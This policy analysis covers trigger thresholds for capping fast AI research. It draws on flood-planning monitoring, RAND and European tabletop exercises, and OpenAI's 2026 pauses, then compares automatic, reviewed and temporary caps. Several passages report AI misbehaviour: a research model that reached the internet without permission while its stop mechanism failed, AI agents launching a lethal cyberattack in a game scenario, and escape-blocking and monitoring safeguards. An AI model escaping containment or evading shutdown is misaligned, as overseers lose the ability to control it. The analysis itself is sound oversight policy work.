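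The best trigger depends on the loss from each kind of error. Suppose the research lost to a false alarm is scored at 10 points and the harm from a missed signal at 100. In a year with four reports and no change in pace, the expected loss from false alarms is 7.4 points with a trigger of 1.25, 2.1 with 1.5 and 0.1 with 2. If the pace has doubled and one report decides the outcome, the expected loss from missing the doubling is 3, 12.5 and 50 points respectively. The trigger of 1.25 is therefore best if the chance of a doubling that year is above 36%, 1.5 is best between 5% and 36%, and 2 is best below 5%.

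If a false alarm led only to a review with a one-point penalty, the earliest trigger would be best whenever the chance of a doubling was above about 5%. Several triggers therefore make sense, with less disruptive responses to early readings and more disruptive ones to later readings. A reading of 1.25 could start monthly reports and an audit, while the cap would take effect only at a higher reading.

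Officials could also wait for two high readings in a row. With a trigger of 1.25, this would cut the chance of a false alarm from 19% for one report to about 3.5% for a pair. But it would delay action by another reporting period, and it works only if the errors are independent, which they would not be if a flawed test produced the same error twice.

False alarms also do damage that a points system leaves out. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that they erode the credibility of a safety policy and create pressure to relax it. A government that had twice capped research in response to false alarms might hesitate to do so again.

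### Timely and reliable signals in flood planning

Dutch flood planners face the same choice between an early signal and a reliable one. The Delta Programme appointed ten experts to watch for developments that should change its plans. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) describes how the developments to watch were chosen.

Floods are poor signposts because extreme events are too rare to reveal a trend in time to act. The planners look instead for related measurements that change earlier and vary less from year to year. One test used simulated weather records for a climate that warms by 4°C by 2100. In half of the records, the gap between evaporation and rainfall showed a statistically significant trend by some point between about 2025 and 2035. Average summer river flow took about ten years longer to show one.

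Measurements close to the cause of a change usually give the earliest signal. Damage figures come later and depend on many other things, but they are more likely to persuade officials, because officials are responsible for preventing damage. The same is probably true of AI. Efficiency figures should move before anything goes visibly wrong, but the break-in at Hugging Face seems to have changed more minds than any efficiency figure.

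Haasnoot and colleagues suggest grading signals by the chance that a trend is only random variation. A signal is strong if this chance is below 5%, moderate between 5% and 15%, and weak between 15% and 25%. A weak signal is enough to justify research or preparation, while large construction projects normally need a strong one. But if a project takes decades to build and finishing it too late would do great harm, planners may have to act on a weak signal or none at all.

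When the Delta Programme's experts saw signs that the sea might rise faster than expected, the programme commissioned research and kept its building schedule unchanged. That was a reasonable response to a weak signal, but it doesn't show that the monitoring system will give a strong signal in time. The programme had not yet put the full system into use when the 2018 paper appeared.

A cap on AI research resembles the exception if the government has prepared badly. With a 12-month lag and an r of 1.9, officials who wait for any signal about the pace will act too late. With preparation, the cap becomes an ordinary case, and officials have time to wait for better evidence.

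### The dispute over trip wires

Planners must decide whether reaching a trigger sets off an action automatically or only makes officials reassess the plan. Sarma and colleagues want clear triggers for reassessing any plan that assumes advanced AI is far away. Their suggested triggers include the automation of half of AI research and AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own. The 50% mark may be close. If Anthropic's figure for research done with only high-level supervision kept rising by about five points a month, as it did from March to August 2026, it would pass 50% in January 2027.

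But Sarma and colleagues advise against committing to specific responses in advance, partly because earlier milestones changed policy little. They also argue that thresholds are hard to specify beforehand, that people dispute what a threshold means once AI reaches it, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They see indicators as useful because they give officials a shared vocabulary and a structure for regular assessment.

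The history is weaker evidence than it looks. Governments had not planned any action for those milestones, so the lack of a response mainly shows that officials rarely improvise one. This could equally be an argument for deciding on the response beforehand.

The point that thresholds can be disputed is stronger. Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but it was less sure of this in private. If a cap had depended on whether the speed had doubled, the company and the government could have argued about it for months.

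Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, and they recommend following several indicators in real time. But faster monitoring shortens only the first step of the policy lag. If officials see the doubling at once but take five months to agree on a response, a government at r = 1.9 will still act too late.

### How officials respond in exercises

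RAND's Day After AGI exercises give some idea of how long agreement might take. Rich Girven of RAND says it had run 52 of them by October 2025, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. RAND has since run hundreds of simulations, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*.

In a typical exercise, 10 to 16 people with no preparation spend two hours playing senior members of the US National Security Council. An expert briefs them on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss what to recommend to the president. Then the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again.

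*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a game in which a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Players did not know who was responsible. They favoured one response if it was China, another if it was terrorists and a third if it was an AI system out of control, and the three responses were mutually exclusive. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents had launched the attack and were spreading around the world.

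The players wanted to turn off the most dangerous systems but did not know which ones they were, or whether the government could shut them down. Many of the systems belonged to private companies. Some players suggested building in physical shutdown switches, which raised concerns about security and civil rights. They also identified actions that made sense whoever was behind the attack, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

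Similar gaps appeared in other scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs in which China launched a $200 billion AGI programme and an American company then said it had reached AGI. Players had to judge whether the technical claims were true. Some wanted a response so aggressive that the government would have had to bypass its normal procedures. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten runs, involving 119 people, about a virus created with AI. Players in those runs gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning.

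The most direct evidence on triggers comes from *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), which describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals were using a government-backed AI model for large-scale cyberattacks. Without agreed thresholds for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks, and acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong product.

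These exercises can't show that agreed thresholds would have led to better decisions, since no comparison group had them. They also can't show how repeated false alarms affect officials, because players face only one crisis. But officials in several countries, facing different scenarios, lacked much the same things: trustworthy information, a way to act on it quickly, and a plan.

### How OpenAI stopped and restarted its own training

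OpenAI faced such decisions in 2026. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, gave a model a "Critical" cybersecurity rating if, for instance, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it was still developing. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating 25 days later, on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026).

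OpenAI had therefore acted on a weak signal that proved correct. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had committed beforehand to pausing development at that level, and describes the pause as the company's first for safety reasons. In this case, a threshold tied to an action changed what the organisation did.

Events played a large part too. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the break-in at Hugging Face and the Astra results as reasons for a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The pause covered the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

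TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a research model got onto the internet without permission on 20 September, and that the mechanism for stopping it also failed. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the safeguards it now applies from research to public release.

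The new rules divide OpenAI's lag into the same steps as a government's. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops it if the system itself breaks down. The whole sequence should take about an hour.

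The 30-minute rule partly avoids the choice between automatic action and human review. People still look at the evidence, but work stops if they remain unsure. Other safeguards rely less on human judgment. Work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) ("OpenAI Publishes Three-Stage Safeguards for AI in Development"). Anthropic has a tool that blocks apparent escape attempts before alerting a person, Fortune (2026) reports.

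OpenAI estimates that monitoring models adds roughly 20% to the computing power they use. It also warns that similar safeguards in its products will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

The case has obvious limits as a model for governments. OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged whether Astra had reached it and decided when to resume. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting the policy as Astra approached the limit. The White House learned of the delay because OpenAI chose to tell it, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Competitors did not have to pause too. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argues that its own guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause.

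OpenAI's triggers also concern dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, while the running example's trigger concerns the pace of research. The halt system would still be useful for a cap. If the law required every leading company to have one, the last step of the policy lag could shrink from months to days. Inspectors would have to test it regularly, because a company might otherwise not discover a fault until it needed to use the system.

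### Automatic, reviewed and temporary caps

The government in the running example could attach three kinds of response to its trigger. The times below are for the well-prepared government and assume a full review takes three months.

| Response | Time from doubling to a cap | Effect of a false alarm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic cap | 2.5 months | The cap stays until somebody lifts it | Takes no account of circumstances |
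| Mandatory review | 5.5 months, if the review favours a cap | Wasted staff time | Too slow at r = 1.9, and may end without a decision |
| Automatic 90-day cap that lapses unless renewed | 2.5 months | Up to 90 days of lost research | May lapse at the worst moment |

The automatic cap makes most sense when false alarms are rare. In the example above, the chance of a false alarm was about 1% a year with a trigger of 2 and 56% with a trigger of 1.25. A legislature is unlikely to tolerate a cap that takes effect by mistake about every other year. Companies also know exactly which number to stay below when the rule is automatic.

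A mandatory review lets the government consider evidence that no one foresaw when writing the rule, such as a faulty test or a foreign competitor about to take the lead. At r = 1.5, the government has about nine months to act after the doubling, so a three-month review fits. At r = 1.9, it has less than five months, and the review would use most of that time.

With the temporary cap, officials review the evidence after acting, while the cap holds the pace down, so the delay does much less harm. This seems the best of the three for a trigger near double today's pace, but the renewal rule matters a lot. A deadlock will end the cap if only the legislature can renew it, while an official who can renew it alone may keep doing so out of habit or for political advantage. A compromise would let the responsible minister renew it once and require a vote after that.

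OpenAI's 30-minute rule suggests a fourth design, in which the review has a deadline and the cap begins if nobody has reached a decision by then. With one month for the review, the cap would take effect 3.5 months after the doubling, early enough even at r = 1.9. Companies would gain nothing by dragging out the argument, because the cap would begin if the question were still unresolved at the deadline.

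### Who can act, and how a restriction ends

A trigger also needs someone with authority to act on it. A legislature has the most legitimacy but is usually slow. A minister is faster but may favour particular companies, and an independent regulator is less political but harder for voters to remove. The government could divide the work, with a regulator confirming the figure, a minister signing the order within a fixed number of days, and a court reviewing it afterwards. The office that measures the pace should not gain power from a high reading.

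The legislature would have to approve most of the details beforehand. The law should specify how companies calculate the figure, what happens if they report late, which research stops first and who pays the inspectors. It might exempt safety research, which OpenAI moved first to its more secure systems so that the research could resume. Companies would then be tempted to describe other work as safety research, so inspectors would need to check those descriptions.

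Other organisations need to know the plan too. Mengesha argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would coordinate if prevention failed. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, and each organisation would file a plan stating its triggers, its planned actions and the resources it had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. An organisation that failed to act when its trigger was met could forfeit a bond.

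The idea of shared triggers borrows from other fields. Countries must report certain disease outbreaks within a time limit, and nuclear regulators share a standard scale for incidents, so nobody has to decide during an emergency when to report or how to rate an incident. Mengesha also cites experiments with climate-themed games in which players wanted to avoid catastrophe but stopped cooperating when they did not know the threshold for it. Shared triggers might help because each company would know what the others would do.

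Nobody has tried the registry. The bond would also give a company a reason to set its trigger so high that it never has to act, since it loses money if it ignores the trigger. Mengesha's proposal to reward better plans, for example with access to public computing power, might offset this incentive. For a cap on research, it would be safer if the government set the trigger and companies filed plans for complying with it.

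The law also needs to specify how a restriction ends. A low reading is not enough reason to lift the cap, because the cap may be keeping the pace low. In the running example, the cap would naturally end once the safeguards are in force. It should end sooner if auditors find that the original reading was wrong.

OpenAI's restart is a warning. The company resumed its largest run after meeting its own new requirements, and a research model got out of its environment 23 days later. Later that September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers write structured safety documentation before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. A government could require the same documentation before lifting a cap and have outsiders check it. It could also let research resume in stages, starting with the projects that are easiest to supervise, and stop it again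 if the inspectors lost track of what the systems were doing.
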